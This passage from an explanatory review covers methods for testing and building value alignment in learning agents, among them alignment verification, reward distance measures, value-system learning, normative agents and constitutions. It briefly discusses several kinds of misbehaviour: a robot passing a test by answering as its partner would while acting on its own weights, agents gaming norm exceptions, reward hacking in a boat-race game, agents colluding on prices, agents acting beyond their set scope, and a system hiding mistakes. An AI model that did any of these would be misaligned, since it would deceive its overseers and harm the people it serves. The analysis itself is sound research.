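| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.60 or 0.40 | Yes | Above 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5) or (0.3, 1.0) | 0.50 or 0.44 | 0.50 or 0.58 | No | Above 0.71 |
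| (0.6, 0) or (0.5, 0.5) | 0.48 or 0.50 | 0.36 or 0.50 | Yes | Below 0.83 |

The choice between pure safety and pure speed adds nothing to the test, because any robot that prefers (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 1.0) will also get it right. If a robot only ever faces these three choices, the other two questions are enough. Any such robot with a safety weight between 0.71 and 0.83 passes both and is exactly aligned, even if its weight is 0.75 rather than 0.8.

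For tasks with many steps, Brown and colleagues replace the scores with the expected total of each feature if the robot takes an action and then behaves as the person would want. Later steps count for less. Every pair of a best action and a worse one then gives an inequality:

robot's weights · (feature totals after the best action − feature totals after the worse one) > 0

The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form a region like the interval above. Linear programming removes any redundant inequalities. The tester computes the region from the person's reward function once and can then check any number of robots without working out how each would behave.

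The proof assumes that the robot maximises a weighted sum of features that the person also uses. If so, a robot inside the region is certainly aligned, but one outside it may be aligned too. For example, suppose options are scored on safety and speed, and a person weighs the two equally. The person is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and likes both better than (0.6, 0.3). A robot with a safety weight of 0.9 chooses (1, 0), which is one of the person's two favourite options. But it prefers (0.6, 0.3) to (0, 1), so it violates one of the inequalities and fails the test.

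The number of questions the test needs depends on what the robot can report. If it can state its reward weights, one question is enough. If it can only give its reward for particular states, the tester needs at most one answer per feature. If it can only choose between pairs of trajectories, meaning sequences of states, the number of questions grows logarithmically with the precision required. In one small grid, where the reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each water square, two comparisons are enough. The robot must prefer reaching the goal to lingering on ordinary squares, and ordinary squares to water.

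### When the tester can only watch

Many robots can't report anything about their rewards, so the tester can only put them in a situation and see what they do. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such trials can establish exact alignment, since a robot that acts at random might happen to act well every time. A robot that makes a mistake 1% of the time in some situation has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials of it without making one.

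They tried three ways of picking the situations:

- They chose critical states, in which the best action is much better than the average one. If four actions are worth 10, 2, 2 and 2, the gap is 10 − 4 = 6.
- They chose the states behind the inequalities that remain after removing the redundant ones.
- They chose the states along the routes that a good teacher would demonstrate to convey the person's reward function.

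On random grids with up to 50 misaligned robots per grid, the tests that used the robot's weights or its choices between trajectories made no mistakes. Among the tests that used only actions, those based on teaching routes were the most accurate and occasionally passed a misaligned robot. Tests using the states behind the inequalities needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. Tests using critical states did worst, because the number of critical states grew with the size of the grid even when the reward function was no more complex, and the results depended heavily on how large a gap counted as critical. The misaligned robots had random weights, so most were probably far from the person's weights, and a nearly aligned robot would be harder to catch.

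Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea of critical states in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, but used them differently. They showed people the states that the robot itself treats as critical, and what it does there, so that people could judge whether to use the robot and when to take over.

In their first study, 72 people either saw a set of critical states for a program that plays the video game Pong or read only that it wins 95% of the time. People trusted the program significantly less if one of its moves was wrong, but not if the set left out an important state or included one that didn't matter. Almost half took over in a critical state even after seeing the program handle similar ones correctly.

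The second study used two simulated cars. One crashed about once in 700 time steps and the other about once in 640, and the worse car failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. The 60 participants saw each car in ten critical states, in random states, or on a one-minute drive. Only those who saw the critical states took over significantly more often from the worse car than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also reported less trust in the worse car, but that difference was not significant. They took over from both cars less often than the other groups did, including from the worse one.

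A robot that hasn't learned that red lights matter won't include them among its critical states, so the viewer has to notice that they are missing. The Pong players mostly didn't react to such gaps. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the critical states from the person's reward function and testing the robot in those states.

### When the person can't state the weights

Few people could put numerical weights on their values, such as 0.8 for safety. When they can't, Brown and colleagues have them compare pairs of trajectories, estimate the weights from the answers, and reuse the same pairs as the test. They drop pairs in which the two trajectories' estimated values differ by less than ε, since an acceptable robot might answer those differently, and then drop redundant pairs. A robot passes if it agrees with the person on every remaining pair.

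One experiment tested reward functions against a simulated person's values in a driving simulation. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them had only six questions, left after 100 were filtered. Collecting more than 50 answers from the simulated person hardly improved accuracy. A classification counted as correct if it agreed with the result of a questionnaire with more than 1,000 questions of the same kind. The experiment therefore shows that a short test can replace a long one, but it doesn't show that the cars that pass drive well.

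The researchers also ran a pilot with their own preferences. They counted a reward function as aligned if the best drive under it looked reasonable to them. They call this procedure unjustified because it ignores states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches. The best test reached 72% accuracy on a set that they had tried to balance between aligned and misaligned functions, so guessing would get about 50%. The 72% is the highest result over many values of ε, so a tester who had to choose ε in advance might do worse.

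### One test for every environment

Each of these tests applies to only one environment. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build any environment needs only two of them, and that passing in both shows alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the robot's actions have different effects there.

Suppose a person's rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and one state is worth 0.7. In the first test world, the robot can stay in this state forever or take a gamble with a 65% chance of ending up in the best state and a 35% chance of ending up in the worst, so it should stay. In the second world, the chance of the best state is 75%, so it should gamble. A robot that does both must value the state at between 0.65 and 0.75. The tester sets up the same pair of choices for every other state, with the odds just below and just above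 that state's value.

In the proof, the tolerance on each reward, 0.05 here, equals ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, ε is 1, so the robot's total is never more than 1 below the best, on a scale where the highest possible total is 10. The tests take more work than their number suggests, because each one asks for the robot's action in every state. With 1,000 states, that makes 1,996 answers. Testing a warehouse robot would also require building an environment where it can choose gambles that could lead to any outcome.

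### How far apart are two reward functions?

A driving test gives a pass or a fail. Researchers who develop learning methods would rather have a number that shows whether one learned reward function is closer to the truth than another. Gleave and colleagues proposed such a distance, which they call EPIC. It first removes any potential shaping from both functions, then computes the correlation ρ between the rewards they give to the same set of steps:

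distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are opposites. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change it.

In the safety and speed example, suppose the two scores vary independently and by the same amount, and there is no shaping to remove. The robot with a safety weight of 0.6 is then at a distance of 0.17 from the person. Robots with safety weights of 0.72 and 0.90 are almost equally close, at 0.063 and 0.067, but the robot with 0.72 passes the driving test above and the one with 0.90 fails. This can happen because the distance averages over all the steps, while the test depends on which choices the robot will face.

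Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in a simulated maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions by several methods and measured the distance of each from the true one. They then trained new agents on the learned functions and scored those agents by the true reward. They did this in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Because the distance depends on which steps are used to calculate the correlation, they took steps from an agent that moves at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two.

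| Reward function | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | Score, original maze | Score, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
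| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned reward functions, those a small distance from the true reward also had good scores in both mazes. The adversarial methods, which train an agent and a reward function together, show that an agent's performance can hide a bad reward function. The agents trained alongside these functions scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The functions' poor quality became clear only when a new agent was trained on them from scratch.

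Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward function to make the distance measure fail. It matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Random agents and experts rarely go there, so on steps from either one, Mirage looks better than any learned reward function. Steps from a mixture of the two reveal the difference. Gleave and colleagues note that any method that treats the reward function as a black box can evaluate it only on the steps it has tried.

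They also prove that a small distance limits how much worse a robot will do:

loss ≤ 16K × (size of the rewards) × distance ÷ (1 − γ)

K is larger when the chosen steps cover the robot's actual behavior less well. The formula offers some reassurance in principle, but it is often too loose to use. On a nine-square grid with four actions and evenly spread steps, K can be as high as 324. If all the rewards are similar in size, the formula then gives no guarantee unless the distance is below about 0.0004.

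Skalse and colleagues criticise the bound for a different reason. It scales with the size of the reward numbers, but what matters is the gap between the best and worst the robot could do. If the robot's choices make little difference, the bound can permit a loss larger than that gap. Their own family of distances, STARC, accounts for how the environment responds to actions. For instance, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 5 and 5. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all behaviours in the same order. It also bounds the worst possible loss from above and below, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for that loss to be small.

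The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance, across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The best choice for a particular robot is less clear. EPIC ignores the environment by design, which suits a robot that may be moved somewhere new, whereas a STARC distance applies to one environment and must be recomputed for the next. The estimates can also be poor. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions and 1.71 between two opposite ones. These estimates rank the pairs correctly but are too inaccurate to set a pass mark.

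### Scores based on people's rankings

All these distances require the true reward function, which is almost never available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the reward functions learned by different methods and trusting the largest cluster of similar ones. That would help if the methods failed in different ways, but they would probably share any error that comes from the people who supplied the data.

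Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use people's preferences instead. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same pairs, and their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures the agreement. In the form that *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it, the score is

(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

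where P and Q are the numbers of pairs that the two rank alike and oppositely, X is the number that only the reward function ties, and Y the number that only the person ties. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 full disagreement.

The robot with a safety weight of 0.6 agrees with the person on two of the three choices in the table above, so it scores (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. Adding ten choices as easy as (1, 0) against (0, 1) would raise the score to 11 ÷ 13 = 0.85 without changing the robot. The formula also gives a disagreement about a scratched bumper the same weight as one about a pedestrian. The score is therefore best for comparing reward functions on the same set of carefully chosen pairs.

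Even a good measure of the robot's objective may not capture what people want from a partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) had 241 people play the cooperative card game Hanabi with AI partners and compared their preferences with measures computed without people. Measures such as how varied the AI's actions were and how well it played with other AIs predicted people's preferences better than the team's final score did.

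### Robots that judge whether they have learned enough

Instead of waiting for a test, a robot can estimate its own shortfall while it is still learning. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the shortfall as a fraction:

shortfall = (best total − robot's total) ÷ (best total − total from acting at random)

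This makes the threshold easier to interpret than Brown and colleagues' ε, which is in units of reward and changes if someone rescales the rewards. If the best behaviour earns 100 and random behaviour 0, a robot that earns 70 has a shortfall of 0.3.

The robot doesn't know the true reward function, so it works with the ones that could explain the demonstrations:

1. It infers how probable each possible reward function is, given what the person has shown it.
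2. It draws a sample of these functions and computes its shortfall under each one.
3. It takes a pessimistic value, such as the 95th percentile, and moves a little higher to allow for sampling error. With 100 samples, it uses the second-highest value.
4. If this value is below the threshold, the robot announces that it has seen enough. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

In simulations, it almost always stopped at the right time. It also needed far fewer demonstrations than earlier theoretical guarantees, which required about 65,000 even at a threshold of 0.5. Letting the robot choose where to receive demonstrations reduced the number by about another 13%.

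Eleven people then taught simulated robots in a grid world and a driving task. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot stopped after seeing demonstrations for 22% of the states in the grid and 25% in the driving task. A robot that stopped once its behaviour had settled needed demonstrations for 45% and 69% of the states. People rated the results of the new method slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The human teachers also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, who picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose informative examples, as the teachers in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning do.

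### What a pass leaves open

A test's reliability depends on the answers used to build it. In the study by Trinh and colleagues, 14% of people's demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving task did not show the best action under the reward function the person was teaching, which in some cases they had designed themselves. At the 8% rate, 39% of six-question tests would contain at least one wrong answer and would fail a perfectly aligned robot. Dropping close calls, as Brown and colleagues do, should remove many of these mistakes. Trinh and colleagues' method wrongly announced success less than 5% of the time until about 20% of the demonstrations were bad.

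Missing features are harder to deal with. Suppose a robot's objective also rewards saving battery power, but both options in every test question use the same amount. The robot passes the test, then takes a dangerous shortcut when its battery is low. A robot that assesses itself has the same problem, because its 95% confidence covers only the reward functions it can represent. Brown and colleagues reply that a robot can sometimes detect that its features don't explain what a person does, and that a test with imperfect features still has some value. Their evidence for the second point, the pilot, is weak.

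A robot can also pass the test and then disagree with the person on a choice the test didn't include. The robot with a safety weight of 0.72 gives the person's answer to every question in the table above. But when offered (0.5, 0.5) or (0.4, 0.8), it takes the faster option, while the person would take the safer one. The person loses only 0.02, so the robot may still be approximately aligned. If the stakes were 100 times as large, though, the loss would be 2.

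Brown and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that one reward function produces both the robot's answers and its actions. A robot that recognised the test could break this link by answering every question as its partner would and then acting on its own weights. This would not take much sophistication, since the non-adaptive learner in the search mission already inferred its partner's weights while planning by its own. Using new questions each time would stop a robot from memorising the answers, but not from working them out. It would be safer to test the robot in situations it can't tell apart from ordinary work, which rules out the two specially built worlds with their gambles.

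## Can explicit values and norms be built into systems that learn?

A learned reward function is hard to test partly because none of its parts is labelled "safety" or "speed". To keep such labels in systems that learn, researchers have learned a separate reward for each named value, trained agents under explicit norms, and written norms in plain language for a large model to follow.

### Learning what values mean and how much they matter

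The method in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns the meaning of each value from experts' judgements, and the weight that each agent gives it from that agent's behaviour. In the paper's example, a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability chooses between two routes:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
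|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although efficiency matters more to them and the city route is faster. Under a strict ranking of the two values, they would have driven through the city.

This prediction depends on the size of each gap, so the experts have to do more than name the better trip. For each value, they give a number y between 0 and 1:

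y = e^(first trip's score) ÷ (e^(first trip's score) + e^(second trip's score))

Comparing the city route with the motorway gives 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. A neural network adjusts its rewards until they reproduce these numbers, and so recovers the gaps of 0.3 and −0.8. If the experts had named only the better trip, an efficiency gap of 3 would fit their answers equally well, and the learner would wrongly send the driver through the city.

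The paper proves that the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, as long as a chain of comparisons links all the trips and training finds the best fit. This result covers only the trips in the data. But if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a few well-chosen trips are enough to extend the result to all trips. With three features, for example, four trips are enough.

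Few people could give numbers like 0.57, so the researchers suggest having them rate each trip on a scale and converting the ratings. But a coarse scale can distort the gaps between routes. If the two routes are rated one point apart on each value, the gaps become 1 and −1, and a driver with weights of 2 and 1 would seem to prefer the city route.

Behaviour alone would be a poor guide to what a value means, because it shows little about options that an agent never chooses. It is more useful for finding the weights once the meanings are known. The method starts with arbitrary weights, computes how often an agent with those weights would take each action in each state, and adjusts the weights until these frequencies match the real agent's.

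The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise balances professionalism, such as containing a fire only with the right equipment, against proximity, or saving lives above all else. In Roadworld, drivers cross a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The accuracy figures below are the share of 1,000 random pairs of action sequences that the learned model ordered correctly.

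| Result | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used in training | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Accuracy with learned meanings and known weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy with learned meanings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |
| Largest error in a learned weight | 0.002 | 0.22 |

The errors in the Roadworld weights arise because fast roads also tend to save fuel. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The method recovered 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, because a driver with those weights would take the same routes. This does no harm in the same city, but it would matter if a new road saved one unit of time and used four more units of fuel, with equal comfort. The real driver would take that road for a gain of 0.67, while a driver with the learned weights would refuse it, because 0.45 − 4 × 0.15 is −0.15.

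These results come from ideal conditions. The simulated experts' comparisons came directly from the true rewards, without human error, and the researchers gave the algorithm the agents' actual policies instead of a sample of their choices. The agents also really did maximise a weighted sum of the values. According to the paper, nobody has yet run the method on real data about sequences of decisions. The paper also assumes that everyone broadly agrees on what each value means, which fails in cases like the dispute over guns and security.

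The weights are easy to inspect because there is one number for each named value. In Roadworld, the meanings are easy to inspect too, because each is a weighted sum of fuel, comfort and time. In Firefighters, each meaning is a neural network with three hidden layers. The network can score any action in any state, but inspecting it doesn't show why evacuating a floor scores higher than preparing equipment. The model does not represent norms. A fine only changes the probabilities of what happens after an action, so in the model it is no different from any other obstacle.

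### One meaning, several groups

People in a society may agree on what safety means and still weigh it differently. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn one shared meaning for each value and a set of weights for each group of like-minded agents. The algorithm works as follows:

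1. Each agent compares pairs of action sequences, saying which is better on each value and which it prefers overall.
2. The algorithm fits a reward for each value and several candidate sets of weights. It assigns each agent to the weights that best predict its overall preferences, then refits and repeats.
3. It trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so the same policy can act for any group.
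4. It shows some of the agents pairs of sequences that this policy produced, adds their answers to the data, and returns to the second step.

More groups would fit the agents better but describe the society less concisely. The algorithm therefore tries to minimise

(1 − average share of preferences predicted) ÷ (1 + disagreement between the two most similar groups),

where the disagreement is the share of pairs that the two groups order differently.

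The tests used a smaller version of Firefighters, with 15 simulated agents who had five value systems between them, and a driving task in which a car has to reach its destination while protecting pedestrians and avoiding bumpy roads. The driving task had 28 agents and 14 value systems. One rival method skipped the fourth step and used only the initial comparisons. Another collected new comparisons, as the full method does, but did not look for groups while learning.

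| Result | Initial comparisons only | Existing method, no groups | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: preferences predicted | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Firefighters: largest loss | 46.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Car: preferences predicted | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Car: largest loss | 18.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The largest loss is how far the groups' policies fall short of the best possible behaviour under the weights that make this shortfall greatest. The first column shows why the fourth step matters. In Firefighters, an agent trained on rewards that predicted 91.5% of preferences behaved very badly, because the rewards did not generalise to the situations it reached. The Mirage reward function, which looked right on familiar steps, failed in a similar way.

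In the car test, the full method learned the meaning of safety better than that of comfort, agreeing with the agents on 88% of comparisons about safety but only 75% of those about comfort. It found four or five groups in Firefighters, close to the true number, but only four to six in the car test. Combining similar value systems is part of the method's aim, but an average score can hide an agent whose values the groups represent poorly. If the model predicted 27 agents perfectly and did no better than guessing for the last one, it would still average 98%.

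Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also report that two groups with different weights sometimes learned the same policy. In Firefighters, only 47% of the groups' weights produced a policy exactly on the true Pareto front, although the rest produced policies close to it. An inspector could therefore read a group's weights correctly and still be slightly wrong about how its agent behaves.

### Making the ethical policy the best one

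The simulated car comes from work by Manel Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues, who start with values and norms that a designer has specified. Their agent pursues its own goal and also receives rewards for respecting its ranked values and obeying norms. The designer weights these extra rewards so that the policy with the highest total reward is also ethical.

Suppose a taxi gets a reward of 10 if it keeps to the speed limit and 14 if it speeds, which counts as one violation. With a penalty of 3 per violation, speeding is still better, at 11 against 10. With any penalty above 4, keeping to the limit is better. In general, let D be the most task reward that any policy can earn beyond the best ethical policy, and let d be the smallest ethical shortfall of any policy that isn't ethical. Then any penalty weight above D ÷ d makes all the best policies ethical.

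Such a weight exists if there are finitely many states and actions, total rewards are bounded, and at least one ethical policy is possible. The weight can be very large when an action only rarely causes a violation. If a shortcut adds 4 to the agent's reward and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a violation, the weight has to exceed 40,000. Penalties that large may make it hard for the agent to learn anything about its task.

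The guarantee applies only to the best policy, so it does not cover an agent that stops training before finding it. It also depends on the ethical reward covering everything that matters. The ethical reward and its weight remain explicit, and a designer can check how the weight was calculated, but the trained policy does not record which actions the agent avoids for ethical reasons.

### A conscience made of arguments

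Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, objects to adding violation penalties to task rewards. If rewards are unbounded, a large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty. Cancelling the reward whenever a violation occurs doesn't work either, because it raises a negative reward to zero and adds no penalty for a second violation.

His agent instead learns two estimates for each action in each state, one of future task reward and one of future violations. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. For example, a taxi might expect a reward of 8 and one violation if it stops on the road, and a reward of 6 and no violations if it drives on to a car park. It would drive on, even if the reward for stopping were 800. If every action is expected to lead to violations, the agent still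 picks from those with the fewest.

A program called the judge counts violations by comparing the arguments of several stakeholders. Each stakeholder has an avatar, a set of rules that turn facts about the situation into arguments. In the thesis's example, a taxi has stopped on a city street next to an almost empty car park. The norm against stopping on the road applies, but the taxi company's avatar supplies an exception for taxis, which need to let customers in and out. The police avatar attacks this exception with the argument that there are free parking spaces nearby. Nothing attacks that argument, so the taxi has violated the norm and receives a signal of −1. If two arguments attack each other, the judge can use a ranking of the stakeholders to decide between them.

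With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation 20 steps away would count only 12% as much as an immediate one. Alcaraz advises against discounting violations in tasks that have an end, so that the agent doesn't ignore a violation it can no longer avoid.

Because the agent compares estimated violations before it considers reward, a small estimation error can make it reject the better action. If two actions both lead to no violations but an imperfect estimate gives one of them 0.001 violations, the agent discards that action, however much more reward it would bring. An earlier agent by Neufeld, on which Alcaraz builds, accepts every action whose estimate is below a threshold, but somebody has to set the threshold by hand.

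After training, the taxi no longer needs the judge, and the company can remove the avatars from the judge to keep the stakeholders' information private. If there is an accident, an investigator can reconnect them to work out which norms applied and why. The investigator can't find those reasons in the taxi, because it learned only from the verdicts. If every street with free parking in the training data also had trees, the taxi might have learned to avoid stopping near trees.

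People can still change some norms after training if the agent has practised with a label for each norm that turns it on, turns it off or leaves it to the agent's usual reasoning. Ten norms have 59,049 combinations of labels, so the agent would see only a few of them often during training. Alcaraz suggests leaving the most sensitive norms out of this system, since an attacker could use it to turn them off. Adding a new norm requires further training, because the agent has never learned what would violate it.

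Exceptions create another problem, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. An agent may game the norms, for example by bringing about the conditions for an exception. In the taxi example, one of the company's arguments is that the customer will be late. If this justified speeding on an empty road, the taxi could wait until its customer was late and then speed legally. Giving priority to avoiding violations doesn't prevent this, because no violation occurs. Alcaraz defines the problem, proposes ways to reduce it, and tests them on small simulated decision problems.

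### Norms in plain language

The two norms in the taxi example need 13 rules, which still cover only the circumstances that people anticipated. If the taxi stops because a child has run into the road, none of the listed arguments covers this, so the norm against stopping still applies. A language model given the instruction "do not stop on the road unless you have to" could recognise the exception without anyone having listed it.

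A set of such instructions is often called a constitution. Developers can include it in the text the model reads each time it acts, or train the model on it. In one form of training, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle from the constitution and rewrites it, and the developers then train it on the rewritten answers. A language model can also check each of a robot's planned actions against a constitution before the robot moves.

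A constitution in the prompt can be changed in minutes, and anyone with access to the prompt can see exactly what the model read. When a constitution is used in training, its effect is spread across the model's weights, and changing a sentence has no effect until the developers train the model again. In both cases the text is public, but nobody can look up how the model interprets a phrase such as "have to", whereas in Alcaraz's judge one can list every argument that defeats a norm.

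Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) survey more than 200 publications on agents built from language models in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. They write that principles people set in advance make alignment more transparent, while values a model learns from data on human behaviour can carry over the biases in that data. They arrange principles in three levels, with higher levels constraining lower ones: universal values, those of a country or industry, and those of an organisation. A delivery company could then tell a robot to be quick, but could not tell it to break traffic law. The survey leaves out individual people's values, which the methods that learn weights try to find. The two approaches could be combined, with written principles for what everyone must respect and learned weights for choices within those limits.

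Written norms give weaker guarantees than the judge, which always reaches the same verdict when given the same facts, arguments and ranking of stakeholders. A language model may change its verdict when someone rewords the question or reorders the reasons. Order also affected the rankings in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*. If a model misjudged one decision in 200, a robot using it for 1,000 decisions a day would make about five mistakes daily.

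A judge that applies formal norms can still reach the wrong verdict if it receives the wrong facts. Alcaraz notes that a designer can use another AI system, possibly a language model, to extract facts such as "on the road" from an image. If that system misclassifies a lay-by as the road, the judge will find a violation where there was none. The advantage of formal norms is that an investigator can see which fact was wrong and correct it without changing the norm.

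### Norms that nobody wrote

Agents that exchange messages may also develop norms among themselves. Zeng and colleagues point out that agents can acquire values by interacting, and that new behaviour can emerge even when designers set the rules of interaction in advance. Small biases shared by the agents matter a great deal in such groups.

Suppose 100 agents use two equally good report formats, and half start with each. When two agents with different formats meet, one adopts the other's. If each format is equally likely to win, the group eventually settles on one of them, with a 50% chance for each. If the first format is only 10% more likely to win than the second, it takes over the whole group more than 99% of the time. In a group of 20, it takes over 72% of the time. Agents that run on the same language model probably share many such leanings, so a tendency too weak to notice in one agent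 could decide the convention for the whole group.

A single stubborn agent can have the same effect. If one agent never changes its format and the others switch as before, they always end up adopting its format, even if all 99 of them started with the other one. Real language-model agents don't copy one another this mechanically, since they remember earlier exchanges and may give reasons. But the example shows that general agreement among agents is poor evidence that a convention is good for the people they serve. Agents selling on the same market might settle on never undercutting one another, a convention that none of their owners wrote.

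Such a convention is not stored in any one place. If the agents write to one another in ordinary language, the operator can look for it in their messages, although the agents may never state it. The operator can also treat the observed pattern as a candidate norm and simulate the market with and without it, as Montes and Sierra do with tax codes, to see how it affects prices or equality.

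## Where do these models fall short for highly capable AI?

Simulating a market with and without a norm shows the norm's effect only if the simulation includes everything the agents can do. Most of the methods described so far depend on similar assumptions, which are reasonable for a grid world or an auction site but become less so as agents become able to do things their designers never thought of.

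### Closed worlds

Sierra and colleagues take their model of the world from earlier work on online social systems. In this model, agents inhabit a social space where the kinds of things that can exist never change, and all agents share one state of the world. That state changes only through admissible events and actions that comply with the rules.

An auction site that rejects late bids fits this description because a late bid changes nothing, but an AI agent that can browse the web and write programs does not, because it can act in many places that the site's operator doesn't control. In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had acted outside the scope set for them. These reports don't show how common the problem is, but they count against any guarantee that holds only while agents follow the rules.

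A model can't evaluate a norm that affects only things missing from its fixed list. For example, sellers' agents might start posting fake reviews on another website. If the model's state records only bids and balances, a ban on fake reviews leaves every simulated state unchanged, so it scores the same as no ban.

Defenders of the norm models can answer that designers can build a closed world instead of assuming one. An agent that can spend money only through an account with a limit of €100 a day can't spend more, however clever its plan is, unless it finds a fault in the software. Results about norms then hold for its spending, though not for what it tells people. This is a good answer for agents with narrow jobs. But people want capable agents for jobs that need wide access, and every new permission lets an agent affect more things that the software doesn't control.

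### Measurable values

Value grounding replaces a value with something measurable, and a rough measure can serve well until someone searches hard for ways to raise it. Suppose an online shop uses customer ratings to measure good service. Honest strategies score between 0 and 10, but one strategy in 1,000 manipulates the ratings, scores 100 and leaves customers worse off. A program that tries 10 random strategies and keeps the best has a 1% chance of choosing a manipulative one. With the same measure, the chance rises to 63% for 1,000 tries and above 99.99% for 10,000.

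*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a 2016 case in which OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The program learned to circle targets that gave points and never finished the race. Anyone watching could see that something was wrong, but the problem would be harder to see in a shop with suspiciously good ratings. The paper also cites research suggesting that a social network that maximises clicks may lose its users' interest in the long run.

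Economists have studied the same problem in contracts between people. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest. For example, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car, where it is easy to reward speed but hard to reward cooperation with other drivers.

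For example, suppose the car can either push in and save a minute, worth 2, or let another driver merge, worth 3 to everyone on the road. Its sensors detect only half of such courtesies, so the reward for letting someone merge averages 1.5. The car pushes in if it gets the full 2 for saving a minute, but lets the other driver merge if the designer cuts that reward to 1.

To choose the right cut, the designer has to know roughly how much the sensors miss. The comparison with teachers is also limited, because teachers on a fixed salary have other reasons to keep teaching creative problem-solving, while a program that gets no reward for something may have no reason to do it.

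Another suggestion is to reward a system for the wider results of its work, as profit rewards an owner. A photo-tagging program could be scored on advertising revenue and bad publicity as well as on its tags, which would have penalised Google's system for its offensive labels on photos of Black people. But publicity is also an imperfect measure, because hiding mistakes might be easier for a capable enough system than avoiding them.

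### Readable agents

In value-based argumentation, anyone can look up how an audience ranks life and property. A trained neural network has no entry ranking safety above speed, and the methods used in research on normative multi-agent systems and human-robot interaction offer no way to find such a ranking.

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that behavioural tests can't fill this gap. He holds that calling a system ethical or aligned implies that it acts intentionally, understands the norms it follows and answers for what it does. He writes that people meet these conditions but current AI systems don't.

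Testing has a practical limit too. Sifakis says that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around 10^-8 per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 34,000 years of operation without a failure. Ten thousand copies could do it in a little over three years, but only if the software didn't change during that time.

Even perfect compliance is little evidence of why an agent complies. Sierra and colleagues deliberately leave agents' motives aside, which is often sensible for a platform, since buyers care whether the goods arrive and not why the seller sent them. But motives matter once an agent's options change. Under the tax code that Montes and Sierra tuned for equality, evading costs the richest group more on average (about 39%) than paying (27%). In that group, an agent that believes in paying tax and one that only minimises its losses both pay. If the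 second agent learns to hide well enough to halve its chance of getting caught, evasion costs it only about 19%, so it stops paying, even though the tax code is the same and it had always paid before.

One reply is that we can describe an agent by a norm without finding that norm inside it. Philosophers call this the intentional stance: explaining a thing's behaviour as if it had beliefs and aims. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, by Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, claims that norm inference can work even when the observed agent acts strictly on a reward function. This would let an operator state in words the rule that an opaque agent seems to follow. For the tax agent, though, the inferred rule would have been "pay your tax", which was accurate only until the agent learned to hide.

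### Competent judges
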